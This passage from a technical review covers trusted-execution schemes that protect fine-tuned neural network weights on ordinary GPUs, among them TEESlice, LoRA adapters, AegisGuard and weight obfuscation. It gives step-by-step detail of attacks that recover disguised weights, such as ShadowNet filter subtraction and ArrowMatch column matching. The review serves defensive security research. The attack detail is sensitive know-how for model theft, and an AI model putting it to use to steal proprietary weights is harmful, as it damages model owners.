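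The speed results are also weaker than they first appear. Belikov and Fedotov want a few confidential GPUs to pass work to a larger number of ordinary ones. They report an overhead of 20% to 30% at most batch sizes, relative to sending the same data to another GPU without protection, which is already slow. For 512 tokens, copying the data took about 14 milliseconds with or without GELO. Generating A, mixing and unmixing took 2.8 milliseconds, while the multiplication these steps protect took 0.44. The trusted side of this test also ran on a GPU, so it could probably have done the multiplication faster by itself.

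GELO also sends out only the attention matrices, which account for a third of the weight multiplications in Llama 2 7B. In a working prototype with a 7-billion-parameter model, throughput fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second, mainly because of data movement.

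## Can the private part of a model be trained separately and shielded alone?

Fine-tuning changes every layer of a model, so a company that splits the model afterwards always exposes weights shaped by its private data. Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice to avoid this by choosing the split before training. The company trains small private pieces, called slices, alongside a public base model whose weights stay unchanged, so the GPU holds only weights that anyone can download.

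TEESlice and the four older rules were tested against the same attack, with the same networks and datasets. The thief's surrogate averaged 29% accuracy against TEESlice, compared with 24% for black-box access and at least 73% for the older rules. On average, the slices did about 5% of the arithmetic.

### eNNclave and its single private layer

An earlier system, eNNclave, replaces all the layers on the GPU with public ones and keeps only the private model's last layer in the TEE. This leaves nothing private on the GPU, but accuracy fell by 34% on average when Zhang and colleagues tested it on their own networks and datasets.

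The public layers compute features that suit the public training data, and a single private layer at the end can only recombine them. If those features do not separate two of the company's categories, the last layer cannot separate them either. TEESlice instead adds private weights at many depths, which can correct the features before they reach the last layer.

### Training too many slices, then removing most of them

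Each slice takes the output of one base layer and passes its own output to a slightly later layer. It is about 18 times smaller than the base layer it runs beside. A number α, learned together with the slice, multiplies the slice's output, so a slice with a small α has little influence on the result.

The company begins with far more slices than it needs, one for every pair of base layers less than three steps apart. The training program penalises complexity as well as errors, to reduce α for slices that contribute little. The company deletes every slice whose α is below 0.05, then repeats the following loop for a fixed number of rounds:

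1. Measure the accuracy of the base model together with its remaining slices.
2. If this is above 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model, save this version and delete a few of the slices with the smallest α. Otherwise, delete nothing.
3. Train the remaining slices again.

The company ships the last version it saved. For example, an ordinary VGG16 classified 91.62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the loop would keep deleting slices as long as accuracy stayed above 90.70%.

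The loop never has to test security, because all the private weights are in the TEE however many slices remain. Deleting a slice affects only accuracy and speed. With the older rules, Zhang and colleagues had to repeat the whole attack for every possible split.

Training the slices took as long as ordinary fine-tuning, with half the time spent before the loop and half during it. However, the company also has to train an ordinary model to find out what accuracy to aim for.

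When the model runs, the GPU computes the base model's linear layers, while the TEE computes the slices and the base model's non-linear steps. Single-use masks hide the activations that pass between the two, and Freivalds' algorithm checks the GPU's results. In tests by Li and colleagues, the part inside SGX never needed more than 64 MB, so it fits in the enclave's memory without paging.

### Is 1.23× a leak?

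The relative attack accuracy for stealing averaged 1.23× over the 12 main cases. Membership inference was right exactly half the time, the same as random guessing. Li and colleagues later added two larger networks, which raised the average for stealing to 1.32×.

Here, a figure above 1.00× probably reflects differences in the surrogates' starting points and chance variation in training, although it would normally mean that something private had leaked. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report three attacks that all seem to have started from a public ResNet18 with no private weights, yet the surrogates reached 7.8%, 15.4% and 18.3%. This spread is larger than the average gap of about five percentage points between TEESlice and full shielding.

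They also tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the protected model's structure. An attacker who somehow always chose the best starting point would have averaged 33%, still far below the results against the older rules.

The usual limit on the attacker's data also matters less here. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 on CIFAR-100 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. This is consistent with the design, since extra queries cannot reveal private weights that are not on the GPU, but it does not prove that the two are equal. Results were similar for BART, the language model they tested, where the surrogate averaged 55.5% against TEESlice and 56.1% with black-box access.

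### Accuracy and computation

The slices accounted for 4.95% of the model's arithmetic on average, but the share ranged from 0.34% to 12.48%. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the base for every protected model, including those meant to replace AlexNet and VGG16. The very low shares are all for VGG16, probably because the slices belong to a ResNet18 but are measured against the arithmetic of a much larger network. The 4.4% share for ResNet18 is a fairer figure. These shares also seem to leave out the non-linear steps, which add roughly another 1.5%.

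The choice of base affects the accuracy figures as well. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative loss of only 0.34%, leaving out AlexNet because the stronger base improved it. But ResNet18 was also more accurate than VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to begin with. The clearest test is again ResNet18 itself:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.47% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.94% | 76.79% |
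| STL-10 | 87.51% | 86.22% |
| UTKFace | 86.97% | 88.24% |

The losses on the first three datasets exceed the pruning loop's 1% limit. Either the loop used a looser limit in practice, or it measured accuracy on different images. These losses are small compared with eNNclave's, but a company cannot count on staying within 1%.

### How much of the speed comes from a smaller network?

TEESlice ran faster than 40 images per second in all 12 cases, above the 30 that Zhang and colleagues require for a real-time service. The table gives its speed on CIFAR-10, measured on the same desktop PC as the fully shielded models. The ratios are calculated from the published throughputs.

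| Original model | TEESlice (images/s) | Gain over full shielding | Slowdown against unprotected GPU | Gain over a fully shielded ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.67 | 6.8× | 11.1× | 5.8× |
| ResNet18 | 63.81 | 8.3× | 4.5× | 8.3× |
| VGG16 | 72.80 | 47.0× | 1.4× | 9.5× |

TEESlice's best-looking result, a 47-fold speedup over a fully shielded VGG16, comes partly from replacing VGG16 with the smaller ResNet18. A fully shielded ResNet18 is already 4.9 times as fast as a fully shielded VGG16, and a company could get that gain just by choosing the smaller network. TEESlice contributes the remaining factor of 9.5. Its protected model is 1.4 times slower than an unprotected VGG16 on the GPU, but about four times slower than an unprotected ResNet18.

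The tests by Li and colleagues without a GPU confirm this. The protected replacement for VGG16 processed 52.90 images per second, while an unprotected VGG16 processed 11.22. Protection cannot make the same network almost five times faster, so the speedup must come from differences between the two networks.

The replacement also inflates the average speedup. Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice was on average 18.4 times faster than full shielding over the 12 cases. If every case is compared with a fully shielded ResNet18, the average is about 7.5 times, which is still a large improvement for a model with nearly the same protection.

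In the three CIFAR-10 cases, moving the base model from the processor to the GPU raised throughput by only 23% to 38%. The GPU's work took less than 3% of the running time, so a faster GPU would hardly help.

These speeds also seem to exclude mask preparation, which TEESlice does offline. If the TEE prepares the masks itself, it cannot sustain much more than the 7.67 images per second of a fully shielded ResNet18. The published speeds are therefore realistic for short bursts, or for a device that receives its masks from the model's owner.

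### Adapters as the private part of a language model

Many companies already fine-tune language models in a way that suits this design. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the public weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

y = xW + (xA)B

If W is 768 × 768 and the adapter has rank 4, A is 768 × 4 and B is 4 × 768. Together, A and B contain 6,144 weights, 1/96 as many as W. The GPU can compute xW with public weights, and the TEE only has to add (xA)B.

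Shielding only the adapters saves enough memory to matter even for SGX. Rank-16 adapters on two matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 blocks would take about 17 MB at 16 bits per weight, compared with 14 GB for the whole model.

Li and colleagues adapted TEESlice to use LoRA adapters as slices. They found α too difficult to train in language models, so the pruning loop ranks adapters by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. This is a rough guide, because doubling the numbers in A and halving those in B changes the sum but not what the adapter does.

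They tested the method on four vision transformers, which are image classifiers made of the same kind of blocks as language models. After pruning, the adapters accounted for 0.089% of the arithmetic on average, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The test is weak evidence about models that generate text, because they repeat the exchange between the TEE and the GPU for every new token.

The attention products also remain a problem. Masks are little help here, because both sides of the multiplication depend on the user's input. If the TEE adds masks a and b to the activations q and k, the GPU returns

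(q + a)(k + b) = qk + qb + ak + ab

The TEE can compute only ab in advance. To remove qb and ak, it has to do two more multiplications, each as large as the one being offloaded. If the TEE computes the attention products itself instead, the vectors stored for earlier tokens soon fill SGX's memory, however small the adapters are.

Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention modules with a simpler kind that multiplies activations only by fixed weights. During training, a number β blends the two kinds in each layer, and an added penalty pushes the model towards the simpler one. After training, the company replaces the modules whose β is small. This may bring back the original weakness, because the new modules have weights of their own. If the company trains these weights on private data and then sends them to the GPU, it exposes the kind of weights TEESlice was meant to hide.

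### Adapters from several owners

An adapter is also easy to keep separate from the rest of a service. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes PKUS, a system for companies that want to license specialist knowledge, such as legal procedures, to the operator of a language model. Each company trains an adapter on its own machines and loads it into its own enclave on the operator's server. The operator runs the base model on a GPU and calls the enclave when a request needs that knowledge. A company can withdraw by destroying its enclave.

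PKUS matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, two fairly small language models. It was 8.1 to 11.9 times faster than either running everything on the processor inside a TEE or simply splitting the work between the processor and the GPU. The simple split is slow because every adapter requires communication between the two. Cai and colleagues therefore prune the adapters before deployment and overlap the TEE's work with the GPU's.

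Any design like this also has to hide each adapter's inputs and outputs. Otherwise the operator could solve for the product AB from them, as for any other weight matrix, without breaching the enclave.

### AegisGuard: leaving some adapters outside

In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also find that shielding every adapter causes too much communication delay. In their design, the TEE holds only the adapters most useful to a thief, and the GPU runs the others. They rank the adapters by how much each one contributes to model stealing. To estimate this, they add random noise during training and use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and learns from the results. They then shrink the shielded adapters and the intermediate results that pass through them.

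The thief's surrogate model reached about 39% accuracy, roughly the same as with full shielding. Latency was two to three times lower than in the best earlier partial designs, and the TEE needed a quarter as much memory as in those designs.

These gains bring back part of the weakness of partial shielding, because the adapters on the GPU have learned from private data. The protection depends on how little an attacker can do with them. AegisGuard chooses these adapters much more carefully than DarkneTZ or SOTER chose layers, and the stealing result suggests that the choice works against the tested attacks. But a better attack could extract more from the same adapters, whereas in TEESlice it would find only the public base model in the GPU's weights.

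The ranking also concerns model stealing, and membership inference can depend on different weights. An adapter that hardly improves a surrogate model may still have memorised information about individual records, so a hospital, for example, would need to test for membership inference separately before putting the adapter on the GPU.

A company could delete the less sensitive adapters instead of exposing them, as TEESlice's pruning loop does. If an adapter is of little use to a thief because it does little for the model, deleting it barely reduces accuracy. If the thief doesn't need it because a few queries are enough to learn a substitute, it may still matter to the model. The company then has to choose between losing accuracy by deleting it, speed by shielding it, or secrecy by exposing it.

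Another way to reduce communication is to let data flow in only one direction. *CryptPEFT* does this for a private adapter beside a public model, though it uses encrypted computation instead of a TEE. The public model runs first and passes its results to the adapter, which sends nothing back. This resembles eNNclave, but the private part is better because an automated search chooses the adapter's structure. The system reached 85.47% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 2.26 seconds per inference. The vision transformers with adapters in Li and colleagues' test scored between 89% and 93% on the same dataset. The base models may differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how much one-way flow reduces accuracy.

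### When there is no suitable public base

Small slices are enough only if the base model already does well on related tasks. CIFAR-100, with its 100 categories, was harder than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 needed 5.3% of its arithmetic in slices instead of 3.8%, and it lost more accuracy. A company whose data are very different from the base model's training data could end up with slices too large for the enclave, or with a noticeably worse model.

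The company also has to retrain, because it cannot convert a finished model. It therefore needs the original training data and has to test the new model before release. This is much less work for a language model already fine-tuned with LoRA, because the adapters exist. Weight obfuscation can avoid retraining, which Xiong and colleagues name as an advantage of their system, LoRO.

TEESlice makes most sense on machines with ordinary GPUs. Li and colleagues point out that in June 2024 an H100, which supports trusted execution, cost about $30,000, while an RTX 4090, which doesn't, cost less than $2,000. A customer who already has a confidential GPU can keep the whole model inside the trusted boundary and doesn't need a public base.

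The design does not help an owner who needs to keep the base model secret. The base weights sit unprotected on the GPU, so a company that trained its own language model would expose most of its investment and protect only a few adapters. It could build on someone else's public model instead, but then it would lose whatever made its own model better. *CoreGuard* (Li, Xie et al., 2024) addresses this case by trying to protect a language model's general abilities on users' devices. An owner who wants to keep the base model secret and still use an ordinary GPU has to disguise the weights before sending them there.

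## How does a GPU compute with disguised weights, and why were simple disguises undone?

A company that wants to keep all its weights secret and still use an ordinary GPU can alter the weights before sending them to the GPU. The GPU multiplies by the altered weights, and the TEE corrects the result with a secret key. The correction has to take little computation, since otherwise the TEE could do the multiplication itself. Most early systems therefore did little more than reorder or rescale the columns of each weight matrix. In 2025, Wang and colleagues undid five of these disguises by comparing the columns with those of the public base model. Their surrogate models were nearly as accurate as copies of an unprotected model.

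### Release, multiply, correct

For a layer with weights W and input X, the TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix W̃. The GPU returns XW̃, and the TEE turns this into XW. The TEE, or the model owner's server, prepares W̃ in advance, and the GPU can reuse it for many requests until the next key refresh.

The disguise hides only the weights, so the TEE also has to mask the input, as Slalom does.

### Why not add a random number to every weight?

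The most obvious disguise is to add a matrix R of random numbers, one for each weight, to the weight matrix W. The GPU then returns X(W + R) = XW + XR, and the TEE has to subtract XR. For 512 tokens and a 768 × 768 layer, calculating XR takes 512 × 768 × 768 (about 302 million) multiply-adds, the same number as calculating XW. Zhou and colleagues therefore call this construction self-defeating, although it hides the weights very well.

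The TEE cannot calculate XR in advance because X depends on what the user typed. It cannot have the GPU compute XR either, because the GPU would need R, and anyone with R and W + R can find W.

A mask with a simpler structure takes much less computation to remove. Suppose R = ABᵀ, where A and B are secret matrices with 768 rows and only two columns each. The TEE first calculates XA, then multiplies the result by Bᵀ. Each step takes 786,432 multiply-adds, for a total of about 1.6 million, which is 192 times fewer than for the fully random mask. But the noise is much less random, because all 768 columns of R are combinations of the same two secret vectors, the columns of A.

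For l tokens and a layer of width n, the multiplication takes work proportional to n²l. Wang and colleagues therefore say the correction should take work proportional to nl at most, which is at least a hundred times less at widths like 768 or 1,024.

### Four cheap transformations

Zhou and colleagues found four transformations that meet this limit and appear, alone or combined, in many published systems. The last column of the table shows the results of their formulas for 512 tokens and a 768 × 768 layer.

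| Transformation | Disguised weights W̃ | Correction in the TEE | Work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting columns | WΠ | (XW̃)Π⁻¹ | moves 393,216 numbers, no arithmetic |
| Scaling columns | WD | (XW̃)D⁻¹ | 393,216 divisions |
| Sparse mask | W + S | XW̃ − XS | 3.0 million multiply-adds if 1% of S is non-zero |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | XW̃ − (XA)Bᵀ | 1.6 million multiply-adds at rank 2 |

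Π is a permutation matrix, which puts the columns in a secret order. D is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each column by its own secret number. S is a matrix that is almost entirely zeros, so it changes only a few weights.

A designer can combine the transformations, and the total work is the sum of the work for each. All four would take about 5 million operations in this example, less than 2% of the number in the original multiplication. Permutation and scaling also work on the rows of W if the TEE makes the matching change to the input.

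With a sparse mask, weight obfuscation can overlap with partial shielding. Magnitude leaves some weights out of the matrix on the GPU, which is the same as adding a sparse mask that cancels them, and Zhou and colleagues classify it that way.

### Which systems use which disguise?

The table covers the lightweight systems that Wang and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues analysed, apart from Magnitude and those built on low-rank masks.

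| System | Permutation | Scaling | Sparse mask | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | yes | yes | no | also adds random filters |
| SOTER | no | one number per layer | no | keeps 20% of the layers in the TEE |
| TransLinkGuard | yes | no | no | a different order for each layer |
| CoreGuard | yes | no | no | the same order for all layers |
| KV-Shield | yes | no | no | |
| Tempo | yes | yes | no | |
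| TSQP | no | yes | no | trains the weights to differ from the public ones |
| NNSplitter | no | no | yes | |

TransLinkGuard is built so that a stolen copy won't run properly without the TEE. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) gives each transformer block its own secret order, and the TEE rearranges the block's input to match during the preceding block's feed-forward module. TransLinkGuard combines this step, which it calls authorisation, with a linear layer so that an attacker has more unknown numbers to work out.

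CoreGuard uses a single order throughout the model. Presumably this spares the TEE some of the rearranging, because each layer's output is already in the right order for the next layer. But an attacker who works out the order for one layer knows it for all the others.

TSQP protects compressed models, which store their weights as small whole numbers. The GPU holds these numbers, and the TEE keeps the scale that converts them back to the real weights. The TEE does very little work when the model runs, but training is harder because it includes a penalty that pushes the private weights away from those of the public base model, so a thief gains less from comparing the two.

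NNSplitter, a 2023 system, alters only a small fraction of the weights and sends the rest unchanged. It relies on those few changes to make the copied model useless.

### How ShadowNet hid its random filters, and how attackers found them

ShadowNet does add a random number to every weight, but it makes the GPU do most of the extra work. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*, designed it for image networks on phones, whose convolutional layers consist of filters, small blocks of weights that correspond to the columns of W. The system disguises each filter wᵢ with a secret number λᵢ and a random filter fᵢ of the same size:

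ŵᵢ = λᵢwᵢ + fᵢ

To correct the result, the TEE needs the output of fᵢ alone for the same input. ShadowNet therefore also sends the random filters to the GPU, mixed with the disguised ones in a secret order, and the GPU runs them all. The TEE uses that order to subtract the right random filter's output from each disguised filter's output, then divides by λᵢ.

To save work, several real filters share each random one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a layer grows from 64 filters to 76, so 12 random filters serve all 64 real ones. The GPU does about 19% more work in this layer.

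The design suits phones because the TEE needs very little memory. The development board in the tests had 14 MB of secure memory for trusted applications, while AlexNet takes up 242 MB. ShadowNet increased inference time by 61% to 221% across four image networks, adding 48 to 284 milliseconds. The 2023 version of *ShadowNet*, by Sun, Sun and colleagues, also covers YOLOv4-tiny, an object detector.

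Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker can use the shared filters to remove the noise. The attack has two parts:

1. **Removing the random filters.** The attacker subtracts every filter on the GPU from every other one, which means 2,850 pairs for a layer with 76 filters. If two disguised filters share a random filter, the noise cancels and leaves the difference between two real filters. If one of the pair is the random filter itself, the subtraction leaves the real filter alone. In every other case, some noise remains.
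2. **Finding the order.** The attacker compares each recovered filter with those in the same layer of the public base model and gives it the position of the closest one.

The first part works because the random numbers are much larger than the weights, which was meant to hide the weights. When the random numbers cancel, the spread of the values drops sharply, so a simple threshold is enough to identify the right pairs.

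The attack returned more than 95% of the filters to their original positions. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues say that it recovered 95% of the disguised weights. After brief training, the surrogates averaged 78.2% accuracy over the 12 main cases, compared with 84.2% for an unprotected model and 24.3% for black-box access. In ten of the 12 cases, the surrogate's accuracy was within five percentage points of that of the surrogate stolen with no protection.

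Zhang and colleagues report a relative attack accuracy of 4.28× for ShadowNet, the same as for no protection, but their individual results average 3.98×. The difference comes mainly from AlexNet on STL-10, where the surrogate reached only 36.0% accuracy, compared with 76.6% without protection. Even so, ShadowNet's surrogates were on average more accurate than those for Magnitude and SOTER, and almost as accurate as those for DarkneTZ and Serdab.

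Zhang and colleagues describe the attack without the secret numbers λᵢ. If each filter had its own λᵢ, the recovered filters would have the wrong lengths, and the closest public filter might be the wrong one. An attacker can avoid this by comparing directions instead of distances.

### Fine-tuning barely turns a column

Wang and colleagues presented ArrowMatch, an attack based on directions, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. In BERT-Base, a column of 768 weights is an arrow in 768-dimensional space.

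Permuting the columns changes their order and scaling them changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. If fine-tuning also barely changed the directions, each disguised column would still point almost the same way as the public column it came from.

To check this, Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned columns with public ones across three models and four datasets. They measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The angles in the table are calculated from the average distances.

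| Public column compared with the fine-tuned one | Cosine distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| The column it came from | 0.0006 | about 2° |
| The second-closest column | 0.7999 | about 78° |
| A random column | 0.9951 | almost 90° |

The random columns are nearly perpendicular because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. This makes the correct match easy to identify. On these averages, even if fine-tuning turned a column by 60° or 70°, its original would still be the closest match.

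Wang and colleagues explain the small angles partly by earlier findings that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in only a few independent directions. Those findings alone are not enough, because a change in a single direction can still be large. The measured angles are much stronger evidence.

### A worked example with two columns

Suppose a public layer has the columns p₁ = (3, 4) and p₂ = (4, −3), both of length 5. Fine-tuning changes them slightly, to w₁ = (3.0, 4.2) and w₂ = (4.1, −2.9). The company multiplies w₁ by 0.5 and w₂ by 2, then swaps the two columns. The GPU receives (8.2, −5.8) and (1.5, 2.1).

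The attacker first calculates the cosine of the angle between each disguised column and each public one. A cosine near 1 means the two columns point in nearly the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means they are nearly perpendicular.

| Disguised column | Cosine with p₁ | Cosine with p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (8.2, −5.8) | 0.03 | 0.9996 |
| (1.5, 2.1) | 0.9997 | −0.02 |

The first disguised column clearly came from p₂ and the second from p₁, so the attacker swaps them back. The attacker then rescales each column to the length of its public match. The column (8.2, −5.8) has length 10.04, so multiplying it by 5/10.04 gives (4.08, −2.89), very close to the true w₂. The other column becomes (2.91, 4.07), about 3% shorter than the true w₁. Brief training on the protected model's answers then adjusts the lengths.

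A negative scaling factor would reverse a column's arrow and give a cosine near −1. The attacker could still find the match by ignoring the cosine's sign, then flip the column back.

The same method is fast on full-size matrices. A matrix with 768 columns has about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ possible column orders, far too many to try, but ArrowMatch makes only 768 × 768 = 589,824 comparisons. Together, these take about as much arithmetic as multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices.

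Refreshing the key doesn't help against this attack, because each new key changes only the order or lengths of the columns, not their directions.

### What ArrowMatch recovered

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and ViT-Base, an image classifier. They fine-tuned these models on three image datasets and four text datasets, for a total of 12 model-dataset combinations. The attacker had the public base model and the usual small amount of labelled data.

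They also ran a simpler attack, which trains a surrogate from the disguised weights without trying to undo the disguise. Earlier studies had often used this attack to show that their disguises worked. The percentages below are averages over the 12 combinations, and the relative figures are the published ones.

| Disguise | Simple attack | ArrowMatch | ArrowMatch relative to black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
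| SOTER | 35.7% | 88.3% | 1.68× |
| TSQP | 35.8% | 87.4% | 1.64× |
| TransLinkGuard | 39.5% | 89.1% | 1.68× |
| Tempo | 35.5% | 89.0% | 1.68× |
| ShadowNet | 38.1% | 88.9% | 1.67× |
| No protection | – | 90.1% (weights copied directly) | 1.70× |
| Black-box access | – | 55.5% (no private weights) | 1.00× |

The simple attack did worse than black-box access because scrambled weights are a poorer starting point than the public model. This explains why the disguises had looked so safe. ArrowMatch averaged 1.67× across the five disguises, almost the same as the 1.70× for an unprotected model.

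The black-box baseline again looks weak. GPT2-Base scored only 48.9% and 46.7% on two tasks with two possible answers each, where random guessing would average 50%. Even so, the surrogates were on average only one to three percentage points less accurate than those stolen without protection.

Wang and colleagues also checked the two steps separately on the three smaller models. ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the columns back in their original positions, and after training the recovered column lengths were more than 98% accurate. The commonly cited "over 98% accuracy" in recovering weights refers to these two measures. Within a correctly placed column, the proportions between the weights are exact from the start because the disguise never changed them.

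ShadowNet's random filters are an exception because adding them changes the columns' directions. Wang and colleagues say that an attacker can easily remove such extra operations or convert them to permutation and scaling. Their result for ShadowNet therefore depends on first removing the random filters, as the subtraction attack does.

SOTER and TSQP resisted attack slightly better than the others. SOTER keeps a fifth of the weights in the TEE, which makes it considerably slower. TSQP is the only one of the five designed to keep the private columns from resembling the public ones. Its best result was on GPT2-Base with MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the surrogate reached 73.3% instead of 81.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that a stronger penalty would make the protected model less accurate, because fine-tuning depends on reusing what the public model has learned.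 Turning the columns far enough to prevent matching would probably destroy most of that knowledge.

The attack works just as well when the company fine-tunes with LoRA adapters and then disguises the resulting weights. In tests on three models, the surrogates reached 1.66× to 1.70× the black-box level, compared with 1.75× without protection. Such a company gets more protection by keeping the adapters in the TEE and sending only the public weights to the GPU, as TEESlice does.

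CoreGuard and KV-Shield were not part of the experiments because they use the same disguise as TransLinkGuard. The results for TransLinkGuard should apply to both, as long as the attacker can identify the base model.

### Sparse masks and newer language models

A sparse mask could in principle change a column's direction with only a few very large numbers, but such large changes are easy to spot. Once the columns are in the right order, an attacker can compare each weight with its public counterpart and replace the weights that differ most with the public values.

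Zhou and colleagues included this step in a later attack, which they ran on NNSplitter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard. Their test models included two newer language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Over ten combinations of model and task, the surrogates averaged 90.5% against both NNSplitter and TSQP and 90.6% against TransLinkGuard, compared with 91.1% for the unprotected model and 62.5% for black-box access. They ran each combination only once, but the gap between the surrogates and the black-box level is far too large to be due to chance.

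These tests used only classification tasks and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The method doesn't depend on a model's size or kind of output, so larger models that write text are probably just as vulnerable. Longer fine-tuning on very different data might rotate the columns further, but the gap between 2° and 78° leaves the attacker a wide margin.

### Models without a public base

ArrowMatch needs public columns to compare with the disguised ones. If a company trains its model from scratch and never publishes it, the attacker can still see the directions of the disguised columns but has nothing to match them to. Wang and colleagues say that simple disguises "may also be viable" in this case, but they did not test this.

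Some disguises would protect the weights better than others. SOTER hides only one number per exposed layer, and column scaling hides 768 numbers in a 768 × 768 matrix. An attacker could probably learn so few numbers by training on the protected model's answers, because the matrix's 589,824 disguised weights already contain the rest of the information. A secret column order is much harder to learn this way, because training adjusts numbers gradually and cannot easily rearrange columns.

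Some attacks on the rest of the system also work without a public base model. Saini, Jiang and Liu recovered TransLinkGuard's secret order from reused activation masks alone. The subtraction step in the attack on ShadowNet doesn't need a public model either, although finding the positions of the filters does.

A company that relies on having no public base model must also keep every related version secret. If it publishes an early version or an unprotected copy leaks, attackers can use that version as the reference for any later model fine-tuned from it.

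## Do stronger disguises hold?

ArrowMatch works because shuffling and scaling don't change the direction of any column in a weight matrix. Later designs therefore change the directions, either by mixing columns or by adding a secret mask to them. Two of these designs, ArrowCloak and LoRO, looked about as safe as full shielding in their designers' tests. Attacks published in August and September 2026 undid both, and the stolen models were nearly as accurate as the originals. Newer proposals mix rows as well as columns, or take their masks from established cryptography, but they have been tested much less.

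### GroupCover mixes columns in groups

GroupCover (2024) divides the columns of a weight matrix into groups and replaces each column with a combination of the columns in its group. If W_G holds one group's columns, the GPU receives W_G M, where M is a small secret matrix. The TEE multiplies the GPU's result by M⁻¹ to undo the mixing. Because an exposed column doesn't point in the same direction as any original column, ArrowMatch cannot match it to one.

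This takes more computation than shuffling or scaling. With groups of 16 columns, the TEE does 16 multiplications for each number it recovers, while column scaling needs one division.

Zhou and colleagues point out a weakness in GroupCover, though they did not attack it. GroupCover groups columns by the distances between them instead of at random. Fine-tuned columns lie close to those of the public base model, so an attacker can measure the distances there and guess which columns belong together.

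A correct guess would probably let the attacker undo the mixing. Each exposed column would then be a combination of 16 known public columns, plus a small change from fine-tuning. In BERT-Base, the attacker would have 768 equations in 16 unknowns for each column, which ordinary least squares solves easily.

Random groups would remove this hint. An equal mix of 16 nearly perpendicular columns has a cosine of about 0.25 with each of them. That is barely above 0.20, the average cosine Wang and colleagues measured between a fine-tuned column and the second-closest public one.

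### ArrowCloak and LoRO add masks

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak alongside ArrowMatch, as a defence against it. ArrowCloak disguises a layer with columns w₁ to w_n in three steps:

1. It multiplies each column by a secret whole number and adds up the results to get one secret vector, v.
2. It multiplies each column by a secret positive number pᵢ and adds a secret multiple of v, so that column i becomes pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
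3. It shuffles the columns.

The second step changes each column's direction. To correct the GPU's result for an input X, the TEE calculates Xv, one number per token, and subtracts the right multiple of it from each column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports that for BERT-Base this correction takes 0.20% of the arithmetic of doing the same weight multiplications inside the TEE. In Wang and colleagues' tests against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than a black-box attack.

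LoRO, which Xiong and colleagues also published in 2025, only adds a low-rank mask, so the GPU holds W + ABᵀ. The mask changes every weight. They report a relative attack accuracy of 0.94×, slightly below the black-box level.

In both designs, all of a layer's columns share a few secret directions (just one in ArrowCloak). This leaves a pattern that appears across the matrix but not in any single column.

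### Why the Learning with Errors argument fails

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering ArrowCloak's secrets would be as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many modern encryption schemes. In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers, s, and publishes many pairs (a, b). Each a is a random list, and each b satisfies

b = a·s + e (mod q)

where e is a small random error. For example, let s = (7, 12), a = (20, 33) and q = 101. Then a·s is 536, which leaves a remainder of 31, and an error of 1 makes b equal to 32. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving ordinary linear equations. With the errors and a long enough secret, cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists.

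ArrowCloak's weights fit a similar-looking formula. The public weights equal the disguised weights multiplied by the inverse of the secret transformation, plus the difference that fine-tuning made. Wang and colleagues treated these four terms as b, a, s and e, respectively.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* identifies three faults in this argument. First, the argument runs in the wrong direction. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve requires showing that any method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's problem in the form of LWE, which shows at most that someone who could solve LWE could also break ArrowCloak. There may be easier ways to break it.

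The second fault is in the arithmetic. LWE needs whole numbers, so the argument relies on multiplying all the weights by a large constant and rounding them. If the constant is 1,000, then 0.2 and 0.3 become 200 and 300, whose product is 60,000, but their true product of 0.06 becomes 60. The two sides of the equation no longer match, and taking remainders does not fix this. The remainders are also essential to LWE's difficulty, because ordinary least squares efficiently solves the version without them under mild conditions.

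The third fault concerns randomness. In standard LWE, the numbers in a are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them, whereas ArrowCloak's disguised weights and fine-tuning difference both depend on the private model. In the MOSAIC preprint of July 2026, Chiang and colleagues made the related criticism that an observer can tell the real outputs from those produced when fresh random noise replaces the fine-tuning difference.

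Wang and colleagues had checked whether the fine-tuning differences looked like a bell curve, as the errors in LWE often do. In the later tests, all 73 layers of a BERT-Base model passed this check, but only 1 of an image classifier's 48 layers did. Passing made no difference to the attack described next, which recovered the BERT model's whole column order. The attack still matched 99.9% of the image classifier's columns when the researchers replaced its real fine-tuning differences with bell-curve noise.

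### Finding the shared vector and removing it

The faults in the LWE argument do not by themselves break ArrowCloak, but ArrowRevelio, the attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, does. The attack needs only the public base model and one copy of the disguised weights, with no queries to the protected model and no labelled data.

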